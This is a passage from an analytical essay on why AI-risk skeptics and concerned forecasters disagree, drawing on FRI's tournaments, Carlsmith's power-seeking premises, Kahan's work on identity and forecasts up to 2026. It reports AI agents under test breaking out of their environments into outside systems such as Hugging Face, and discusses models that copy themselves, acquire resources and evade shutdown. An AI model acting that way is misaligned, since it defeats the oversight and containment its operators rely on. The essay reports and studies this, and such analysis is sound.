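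The Harvard shift also looks larger than it is when compared with FRI's results, because the audience started near 50%, where a given piece of evidence moves a probability by the most percentage points. Going from 50.5% to 56.9% multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The same factor would take a skeptic from 0.10% to 0.13%, and FRI's median skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12% in two months. Even the 12-point rise among people who had known only a little is equivalent to a skeptic moving from 0.10% to about 0.16%. A crowd's average and the median of eleven people aren't strictly comparable, but the Harvard numbers are no evidence that an hour with the right speaker would have closed FRI's gap.

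Lack of exposure to the arguments is therefore a reasonable partial explanation for the small updates in the XPT, where only some of the dozens of questions were about AI. It is a poor explanation for those in the 2023 project, because the skeptics had already taken part in the XPT and then spent a median of 80 hours on AI alone.

### Whether each side could restate the other's case

At the end of the 2023 project, FRI asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side, to find out whether the two sides had understood each other. Rosenberg and colleagues then grouped the answers and compared the arguments each side gave for its own position with the ones its opponents gave for that position.

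The skeptics' answers matched the concerned group's own arguments well, covering five of the six categories: past frequencies are little help with something unprecedented, progress is fast, instrumental convergence is likely, alignment is hard, and developers have incentives to be careless. One skeptic, playing the role, complained of his own side's "smug dismissiveness".

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the skeptics' summary contained nothing like the first claim on the concerned group's list. That claim was that many things must all go right for humanity to survive, some of them unlikely. The reader thought this claim and the point about past frequencies described the disagreement better than the skeptics' distrust of long theoretical arguments did.

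This omission is serious if it reflects a real gap in understanding, because the choice between listing what must go wrong and listing what must go right can account for most of the disagreement between the groups. A skeptic can accept that alignment is hard and progress is fast, list both among the things that must go wrong, and still estimate a very low risk.

But the omission may mean less than the reader thought. Under that heading, Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant, who wrote "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that it depends on several things all being true, and five skeptics who made the opposite claim, that extinction would take many steps. If few concerned participants ranked the point among their three best, it is hard to fault the skeptics for leaving it out. FRI also asked for the best arguments, so a skeptic who understood this one but thought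 it weak had no reason to mention it.

The concerned group's summary also left out two of the skeptics' six headings: that there is little evidence AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon for AI to be that dangerous. Some concerned participants came close to these points in answers that FRI filed under other headings, so the gaps depend partly on how FRI sorted the answers.

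The skeptics also credited the concerned group with arguing that a possible disaster on this scale calls for great caution even if it is unlikely, an argument that group itself used much less. This version of the case works for someone who thinks the probability is 0.1%. Some skeptics may have restated the other side's case in terms they could accept and lost its claim that disaster is fairly likely.

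FRI's researchers judged the match themselves and didn't directly ask participants whether the other side had understood them. When asked how satisfied they were with the other group, seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied and one was dissatisfied, while six concerned participants were satisfied and three were not. Some people added that their opponents had misunderstood them or had their facts wrong. A stricter test would ask concerned participants to pick out their own side's summaries from an unsigned set, half of them written by skeptics.

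Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" and allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach. That seems right, because the test only rules out the idea that the skeptics had never grasped why anyone worries about AI. It doesn't show whether they could reason from the other side's starting point, which is harder than listing its arguments.

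People can also come to understand a dispute better without changing their position on it. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed described a change in belief after an adversarial collaboration and 24% described none. Another 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some scholars in this last group said they had learned when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does. FRI's central question was about a single probability of catastrophe, so the answers could not show that kind of progress.

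### Which premises people disagree about

If most people on both sides roughly understand the arguments, it should be possible to identify where they disagree. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), the management scholars Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for those points in podcast interviews. They used language models to analyse what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* had said about AI in nearly 500 episodes, released between 2018 and 2026.

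Two language models independently broke each guest's case into a conclusion and its premises, and a third model reconciled their versions. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a present or past fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgment. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and judged that the conclusions were logically incompatible in 82% of them. In those pairs, the models looked for "root" disagreements, those that wouldn't disappear if the two people settled some other point.

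The researchers compared these root disagreements with how often each kind of premise came up.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgment | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually and many good AI systems to contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks there would be no second chance after a failure.

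On this evidence, telling the two sides more facts about current AI would do little to bring them together. They mostly disagree about what causes what, and those are also the beliefs that different background theories would shape. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated, compared with about a tenth of their factual ones. A listener would therefore hear nearly all the facts, which are relatively undisputed, but miss many of the assumptions that connect them to the conclusion. This may be one reason arguments fail to get across even when both people are paying attention.

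Most of these guests never spoke to each other, so the analysis shows where their stated cases conflict, not what they would still dispute after talking. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check how the disagreements were later sorted by kind. The finding that guests disagree about forecasts is only mildly informative, since people who disagree about the future can be expected to forecast differently. The causal result is more useful, and it agrees with FRI's finding that values were not the main source of the dispute.

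### The same six premises, with different numbers

A 2023 project gives a more exact picture because both sides gave probabilities for the same premises. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had divided the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, later had a group of them review his report and do the same. They first worked alone, then questioned each other on a shared platform, and gave final forecasts in May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their medians with his own estimates.

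| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI capable enough for the argument to apply | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 58% |
| Misaligned systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
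| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | 5% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of his argument. The product of their first three estimates is 42%, twice his 21%. The product of the last three is 0.5% for them and 25% for him, a factor of about 50. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that factor comes from the step between a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human control. These superforecasters had evidently followed the argument. They accepted that dangerous AI was coming and would be hard to align, but thought people would stop it before the worst outcome.

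The forecasters' median estimates for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked for an overall figure. A product of medians need not equal the overall estimate, but the gap may also reflect a known problem with long lists of premises. People may forget to assume that all the earlier steps have happened, or may avoid probabilities near 100%, and either would make the product too small. Good Judgment's survey asked the forecasters about this directly.

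Some of Carlsmith's other reviewers thought the format itself pushed estimates down. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that the report asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. A similar point is missing from the skeptics' summary. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, calls the report clear and well reasoned, but its 5% "much too low". In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replies to such criticism that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many things it requires. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises and in both directions. Careful readers of the same report still reached estimates both below and well above Carlsmith's own.

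Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response to the superforecasters. Their written reviews hadn't persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to defer to their record on such a distant question, and he already knew that many thoughtful people gave lower numbers than he did. But he recognized that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him at least a little less worried.

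A reader replying to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the 2023 results argued that if an argument fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a very strong sign that it isn't good enough, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The numbers in the table don't quite fit this explanation. The superforecasters were more convinced than Carlsmith was of half the steps in his argument, and disagreed with him in particular about how people would respond to a visible disaster, rather than rejecting the argument for its length.

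Carlsmith thinks much of the disagreement lies in how much weight people give to various considerations, and less in which considerations they have noticed. He adds that weights can be harder to argue about, and that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in judging them. A small calculation shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose two people both start at 1% and accept the same five independent reasons for concern, so they could summarise each other's case with the same list. If one thinks each reason doubles the odds of catastrophe, that person ends up at 24%. If the other thinks each reason raises the odds by a fifth, that person ends up at about 2.5%.

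## Group identity and community membership

Two people who accept the same reasons for concern may weigh them differently because of the groups they belong to. The legal scholar Dan Kahan developed the best-known theory of how this happens, identity-protective cognition, in which people tend to weigh evidence in whatever way preserves their standing in a group whose members share a belief.

### What a wrong belief costs

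One person's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, so being wrong does that person almost no harm, while disagreeing with friends, customers or colleagues can do a great deal. Kahan gives the example of a barber in a small South Carolina town who would soon be out of a job if he asked his customers to sign a petition for action on climate change. The barber is better off believing what his neighbours believe, even though everyone suffers if whole communities get the facts wrong. Kahan thinks people unconsciously acquire habits of attention and doubt that protect them, and feel that they are simply reading the evidence.

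One person's forecast makes almost no difference to whether AI causes extinction, just as with climate change. But AI safety researchers who overestimate the risk may spend their careers on a problem that doesn't exist, which gives them a reason to get the answer right and also a reason to avoid finding out that they're wrong. Most superforecasters, by contrast, can be wrong about 2100 without any practical consequence, so Kahan's theory fits them better on this point.

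*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested the theory on 1,111 American adults. Some participants saw the results of a fictional trial of a skin cream.

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse | Share improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw only the four counts, not the percentages. The right method is to compare the two rows, which shows that patients did better without the cream. Anyone who goes by the largest count, 223, will probably conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same counts with the column headings swapped, so that the cream did help. Two more groups saw the same numbers presented as a study of whether crime rose or fell in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns.

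People who were good with numbers did better on the skin-cream problem, but on the gun problem they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Among highly numerate participants, those whose side the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those whose side it contradicted. Among less numerate participants, the difference was 25 points. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people use their ability with numbers to defend their group's position.

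If the partisan difference grew with numeracy, that would be a concern for FRI's exchanges, whose participants were unusually good with numbers. But later studies cast doubt on this part of the result. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, did not find that the difference grew with numeracy, and neither did Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) in a large sample chosen to represent the US population. The partisan difference itself has better support.

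### The same pattern without a motive

In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand object that experiments of this kind don't separate group identity from prior beliefs. Democrats and Republicans usually start with different beliefs about whether gun bans reduce crime, and those beliefs can affect how they reason even if they don't care what their party thinks.

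Prior beliefs can reasonably affect how carefully someone checks a table, even when it has only one correct reading. Suppose a person is 90% confident that a table about gun bans will show less crime, and knows that a quick glance at such tables is right 70% of the time. If the glance suggests less crime, the chance that it is right is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.03), or about 95%. If it suggests more crime, the chance is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%. It makes sense to look again only in the second case. This person will therefore catch most of the misreadings that go against their view and miss most of those that support it, even without any wish to protect a group.

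Tappin and his colleagues ran three studies in which they measured people's prior beliefs and adjusted for them statistically. Political identity still had a clear effect on reasoning. However, they found no evidence that this effect was larger among more sophisticated thinkers, and fairly consistent evidence that these thinkers relied more on their prior beliefs. So identity may well affect how people reason, but much of what looks like partisan reasoning by sophisticated thinkers could be reliance on their prior beliefs. FRI's results are ambiguous in the same way, because the concerned and skeptical groups differed in both community and prior beliefs.

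### How much political identity slows updating

*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) compared how far people with different political views update. The team included researchers who had published in support of three rival positions: that conservatives are more rigid, that neither side is, and that people at both extremes are. They listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity and agreed unanimously on only one, how far people change a belief when they see evidence.

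In two preregistered US studies, a total of 6,181 participants rated the accuracy of political statements, such as that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, from 0 to 100. They then read that research at a named university supported the statement, and rated it again. Each statement had a counterpart that suited the other side, and the researchers randomly chose which one each participant saw.

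Between 54% and 68% of participants, depending on the topic and study, moved toward the evidence. In the first study, liberals moved by 20.4 points on average and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, which included extra people from both political extremes, the figures were 14.7 and 12.8. The gap between the two groups was about a tenth of a standard deviation in each study, but only half as large in the combined data, because liberals made up a bigger share of the second study, where both groups moved less. People with more extreme views also moved slightly less, by at most about 1.5 points per standard deviation of extremity.

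The opponents in this adversarial collaboration agreed on the size of these effects but not entirely on what they meant. Bowes and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers will take a small but consistent difference as evidence that conservatives are more rigid, while others will take an effect so close to zero as evidence that neither side is.

This is some evidence that people with strong political commitments are not generally rigid. It is weaker evidence against identity protection, because the main analysis averages over statements that suited a person's side and statements that didn't. The experiment also had no group that rated the statements twice without seeing evidence, and some people may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. The most useful comparison with FRI's exchanges is the kind of evidence people received. Bowes and colleagues could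 present a research finding that directly supported the claim. No one could do that for extinction by 2100, so a participant who didn't update in 2023 might still have updated a lot in this experiment.

### Community ties in the two exchanges

Many of the people most worried about AI belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, or work alongside its members. About 42% of the XPT's experts (about 34 people) and 9% of its superforecasters (about eight) said they had attended an effective altruism meetup.

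Ties of this kind could account for much of the gap in the XPT medians, at least arithmetically. Suppose that 12 of the 29 AI experts who gave extinction forecasts (about 42%) had attended a meetup, and that all 12 gave high forecasts. The group's median would then be the third-highest answer among the other 17, so it would be at least 3% if just three of those 17 answered 3% or more. But the 42% covers experts in every field, and the true share among AI experts could be higher or lower. Attending a meetup is also a very weak measure of membership, since some people go once out of curiosity and never return.

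The effect of community is even harder to isolate in the 2023 project. FRI found its concerned participants largely through the effective altruism community, and also looked for researchers at organisations such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch, while most of the skeptics were superforecasters. A participant's community, forecasting background and view of AI therefore nearly always went together. To separate their effects, FRI would have needed more participants who didn't fit this pattern, such as superforecasters with high risk estimates or AI safety researchers with low ones.

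Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) announcement argued about which side had more reason to be biased. One reader, a forecaster who had worked on the XPT, thought it was the concerned side, because AI safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, and because stories of damnation and salvation have always given people a sense of meaning. This reader thought the superforecasters "don't really have much to lose" by raising their estimates from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. Another reader objected that FRI had chosen these superforecasters because they gave low numbers, so nobody should treat them as neutral.

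Superforecasters have a professional title to protect, and some of them make money from it. They earned it partly by resisting dramatic predictions that turned out to be wrong, so a high forecast for AI extinction could look like a lapse in the skill they are known for. AI safety researchers may have jobs, funding and friendships that depend on the danger being real. A researcher who came to think the risk was 0.1% might still consider the work worthwhile, but would have a harder time explaining it to colleagues.

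None of this shows that either side's forecasts were biased. Both communities also admire people who change their minds for good reasons. Forecasters are proud of revising their numbers, and many effective altruists make a point of admitting mistakes in public. In such a group, a person might protect their standing by updating, if the others respected their reasons.

Field compares skepticism about AI safety with skepticism about climate science, which has delayed policy, though he also warns against undue alarm. Kahan thinks factual questions become divisive when people treat the answers as badges of group membership, so comparisons like Field's could make identity matter more in future. Someone who sees "AI risk skeptics" as a camp may find it harder to raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% than someone who sees the estimate only as a number.

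### Why a peer's change of mind matters

Rosenberg and colleagues found that whether a group's own peers would update was among the most informative cruxes for both sides. The participants who told the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) that they would follow their peers may have been loyal to them, or may have trusted their judgment.

Trust alone could explain this, even in someone who doesn't care about belonging. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. The skeptic thinks there is a 40% chance that most superforecasters will become seriously worried by 2030 if a catastrophe is coming, and a 1% chance if it isn't. Seeing them become worried would raise the skeptic's estimate to about 3.8%, because this is 40 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. Suppose the skeptic also thinks AI safety researchers had a 60% chance of becoming more worried if a catastrophe is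 coming, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Hearing that they have become more worried would raise the estimate only from 0.1% to about 0.2%, because this is just twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming.

The same reasoning applies to concerned participants. One who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% might think their colleagues have a 20% chance of becoming skeptics if no catastrophe is coming, but only a 2% chance if one is. If the colleagues do become skeptics, the participant's estimate should fall to about 3.2%. In both examples, the peers' change of mind is informative because they seemed unlikely to make it without good reason. The probabilities are invented, but they show that a person can reasonably learn much more from a friend who changes sides than from an opponent who reaffirms their view.

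A question about peers also covers many kinds of news at once. The METR crux concerns one set of capabilities, but superforecasters might become worried because of a test result, an accident, a new argument or something nobody has yet imagined. Someone with no reputation to protect could still find the question about peers more useful than any question about a single event, so its high ranking is weak evidence of loyalty to the group.

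But loyal participants would give the same answers. They might sincerely say they trust their peers' judgment, since in Kahan's theory people don't notice that they are protecting their standing. What people say about a hypothetical change in 2030 also may not match how they would behave.

Whichever explanation is right, reliance on peers could help keep a whole group from updating. If eleven people are each willing to change their forecasts, but only after the others do, nobody will. Each may then conclude that the others have found nothing alarming, when they are also waiting. Participants in both exchanges could see other people's forecasts, so this may have happened, though nobody has tested for it.

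### Openness and conscientiousness

Communities may differ in their forecasts because they attract different people. For example, people with certain personalities may be more likely both to join effective altruism and to believe that AI could end humanity. Membership would then correlate with high forecasts of AI risk even if members had never influenced one another.

During the 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute noticed possible personality differences between the skeptics and the concerned group. The skeptics tended to spend more time on each question, meet deadlines more often and reply readily to email, so the Institute suggested that they may be more conscientious. Some early readers of the report suspected that the concerned group was higher in openness to experience, the trait associated with curiosity and a liking for new ideas. Either trait could plausibly affect forecasts.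 Someone high in openness may take an unusual scenario seriously sooner, while a very conscientious forecaster may keep returning to what has usually happened.

These are only impressions. The skeptics had more spare time for the project or chose to give it more, and busy researchers can miss deadlines and still be conscientious. Most of the skeptics were also experienced forecasters, who were used to giving reasons by a deadline. A standard personality questionnaire would have taken each participant a few minutes.

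Stable traits could explain why the initial gap persisted, since eight weeks of discussion won't change anyone's personality much. But openness should presumably make a person more willing to change their mind. The concerned group's median did move slightly further on the log-odds scale, though with eleven people in each group this is very weak support. Such predictions call for caution, because Bowes and colleagues found that conservatives updated almost as much as liberals when shown evidence, even though previous studies had linked conservatism with lower openness and greater rigidity on questionnaires.

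The groups' different attitudes to theory may have a simpler cause than personality or identity. One reader of the announcement pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to give a theoretical reason for it, while someone who expects the past to continue can just cite the record. If that explains the difference, the same people might have the opposite attitudes to theory on another subject. FRI hadn't checked whether the difference appears in other debates, but has said it wants to. Another reader warned that if the concerned group trusted long arguments only about AI, this could be special pleading for an idea they were attached to. The equivalent test for the skeptics is whether they also distrust long arguments with reassuring conclusions.

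### How to separate selection, trust and identity

An experiment could separate the effect of belonging to a community from the traits that lead people to join it. The organisers of an AI discussion group with more applicants than places could record everyone's personality and forecasts, admit people by lottery, and give the rest the same reading to do alone. If selection explains the connection between community and forecasts, the two groups' forecasts should still be similar a year later. If the admitted group's forecasts shift more, belonging has some effect, though this could come from trust, loyalty or better explanations.

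To separate trust from loyalty, researchers could give participants the same argument about AI, telling some that it came from their own side and others that it came from an opponent. They could also vary whether participants saw the source's forecasting record and whether participants' answers would be visible to their peers.

| What the researchers vary | Expected if selection is the whole explanation | Expected if people trust their peers' judgment | Expected if people protect their standing |
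|---|---|---|---|
| A place in the discussion group, by lottery | No lasting difference | Members move toward the group | Members move toward the group |
| The side the argument comes from | No difference | A peer persuades more, but less so when both sources have equally good records | A peer persuades more, even when the records are equal |
| Whether peers will see the answer | No difference | No difference | People stay closer to their group when peers can see |

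The last comparison could detect identity protection but couldn't rule it out, because if Kahan is right that people protect their standing by habit, they may do it even when nobody is watching.

Earlier experiments had shown that a personalised, evidence-based conversation with an AI system reduces belief in conspiracy theories. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human. This suggests that much of the effect comes from the evidence, rather than from people being more willing to listen to an AI system because they don't see it as belonging to a political side. The result may not apply to arguments about extinction by 2100, which, unlike many conspiracy theories, mostly don't depend on factual claims that someone can check.

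The main practical obstacle is the number of people needed. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 64 people in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. It needs about 1,600 to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is about the size of the political difference in each of the two studies by Bowes and colleagues. The XPT included 89 superforecasters. An experiment with that many people could detect a strong effect of loyalty but would probably miss a slight one. A slight effect, however, would do little to explain why two groups ended up 167-fold apart.

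## What happened when new evidence arrived: forecasters followed from 2022 to 2026

People who aren't persuaded by argument may still change their minds when new evidence arrives. AI systems have improved quickly since the XPT ended in October 2022, giving forecasters almost four years of such evidence. Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, and FRI has started repeated surveys of a new panel of experts and superforecasters.

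### The first 38 answers from the XPT

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 XPT questions that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

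| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio for the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. The ratios multiply to about 65, but all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so the correct combined ratio is probably much closer to the ratio for a single result. Superforecasters should still have given more weight to the experts' view of how fast AI improves.

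Experts' forecasts were further off than superforecasters' on the climate questions, although they had been closer on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected more technological change than the superforecasters on both subjects, so a skeptic who thinks specialists overestimate the pace of change in their own field can cite the climate results.

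When FRI divided XPT participants into four groups by accuracy, it found no consistent relationship between accuracy and estimates of existential risk for 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. If the most accurate participants had mostly given high estimates, the others would have had a reason to raise theirs. As it is, nobody can use these accuracy scores to decide whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate for AI extinction.

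The scores may also be a poor measure of who can foresee a break with the past. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Scores on the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but they would depend heavily on the four related results in the table.

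The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09. Either answer would be about what AI can do, but the two groups also disagree about the consequences.

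### A panel that answers the same question twice

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he wanted to track beliefs about existential risk the way economists have tracked inflation expectations since the 1960s. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years, comes close to this. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and FRI also asks members of the public the same questions. FRI describes the panel as monthly, although the first nine rounds, or waves, took about a year. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Taking part in LEAP is therefore much less work than the earlier exchanges were, and participants don't have to debate anyone.

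In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeated a question from the first wave for the first time. It asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, so dropout can't have produced the change in their answers.

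The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them fell by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters' most common answer also changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

This is the best evidence that events can change forecasts where discussion did not, but the shift was modest. One point on this scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity, and 74% of participants stayed within a point of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down by more than that. Some of those changes are probably noise, since few people would remember how they had spread their probabilities over ten levels nine months earlier. FRI had also published the first wave's results by then, so some superforecasters may have been responding to the experts' answers as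 well as to the news.

FRI also asked the panel about AGI timelines in the same wave, but no similar comparison exists for those forecasts. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

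The XPT medians for advanced AI were 2046 for experts and 2060 for superforecasters. The 2026 study used a different definition and different experts, so the four-year difference between the expert medians doesn't show that experts moved their date back. The order of the two groups can still be compared, because within each study both answered the same question. In 2022 the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, and in 2026 they expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts.

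The superforecasters also expected faster progress than the experts on a more immediate measure, the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups expected the record to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, in May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so both groups may have underestimated AI again.

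Between two surveys of AI researchers taken a year apart, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Both surveys are cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and revised by its human authors. These were separate surveys, so some of the change may come from who answered rather than from people changing their minds.

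### More capable AI, much the same risk

The Forecasting Research Institute said in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP* that questions about risk would come in later waves. Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a catastrophe caused by AI, with the same threshold as the XPT. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives no earlier answers from the panel, so the 2026 answers can be compared only with those of different people in 2022. The superforecasters' 2026 figures come from a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr.

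| AI catastrophe by | Experts, 2022 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 | Ratio, 2022 | Ratio, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 35 | 3 |
| 2050 | 5% | 2% | 0.73% | 0.88% | about 7 | about 2 |
| 2100 | 12% | 5% | 2.13% | 2.4% | about 6 | about 2 |

The two sides seem to have converged a great deal, mainly because the experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 fell by more than half. The likely reason for the fall is that FRI asked a different kind of expert. The XPT had only about 30 AI experts, all willing to spend months on existential risk, whereas LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers and need less than an hour for each survey. There is little reason to think that individual experts became less worried while AI was improving faster than they had expected. To find out how much of the fall came from experts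 changing their views, FRI would have to ask the 2022 experts again.

The comparison is somewhat better for superforecasters, because FRI draws them from a fairly small pool. Their estimate for 2030 is ten times higher than in 2022, although half the time has passed. Their estimate for 2100 has hardly changed, rising from 2.13% to 2.4%, which multiplies the odds by 1.13. Superforecasters in 2026 expect AGI earlier than experts do, and give about the same risk for the century as superforecasters did before ChatGPT existed.

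FRI's conditional forecasts help explain how both can be true. FRI asked people to suppose that AI progress by 2030 would be either slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, or rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow case and 10% in the rapid one. Learning that progress will be rapid would therefore only double the median expert's overall estimate of 5%. According to Insider.gr, the superforecasters' estimates also roughly doubled, so one group's estimate would still be about twice the other's even if AI matched or surpassed the best humans by 2030.

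*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) argues that the slow scenario in LEAP's first wave already described something close to AGI. If Wave 9's respondents pictured something similar for slow progress, the contrast between slow and rapid progress understates how much capability matters to them.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2023 had disagreed with him on nearly the same point.

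### Do the incidents of 2026 meet the 2023 crux?

The best crux from the 2023 project was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median skeptic said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, as Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) and Insider.gr report.

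The Hugging Face incident doesn't appear to meet the crux. Getting out of a test environment and into another organisation's systems is evidence that AI can get past restrictions, and perhaps that it could obtain computing resources, but not that it can copy itself and keep running while people try to shut it down. The question also requires an evaluator to reach a conclusion about all three abilities. METR investigated the incident and described how hundreds of agents had coordinated, but neither Axios nor Insider.gr reports that METR reached such a conclusion.

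Forecasting questions often exclude relevant events that narrowly miss their definitions. In Wave 9, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. FRI didn't count the suspension as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the models. Scoring requires a strict reading, but people updating their beliefs should still take such an event into account.

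The skeptics' own answers suggest roughly how much the incidents should have changed their forecasts. Suppose the median skeptic raised their probability of METR's finding from 1% to 10% after the incidents. Their estimate of existential catastrophe would then nearly double, to 0.19% (0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 0.1%), though rounding could hide a change that small.

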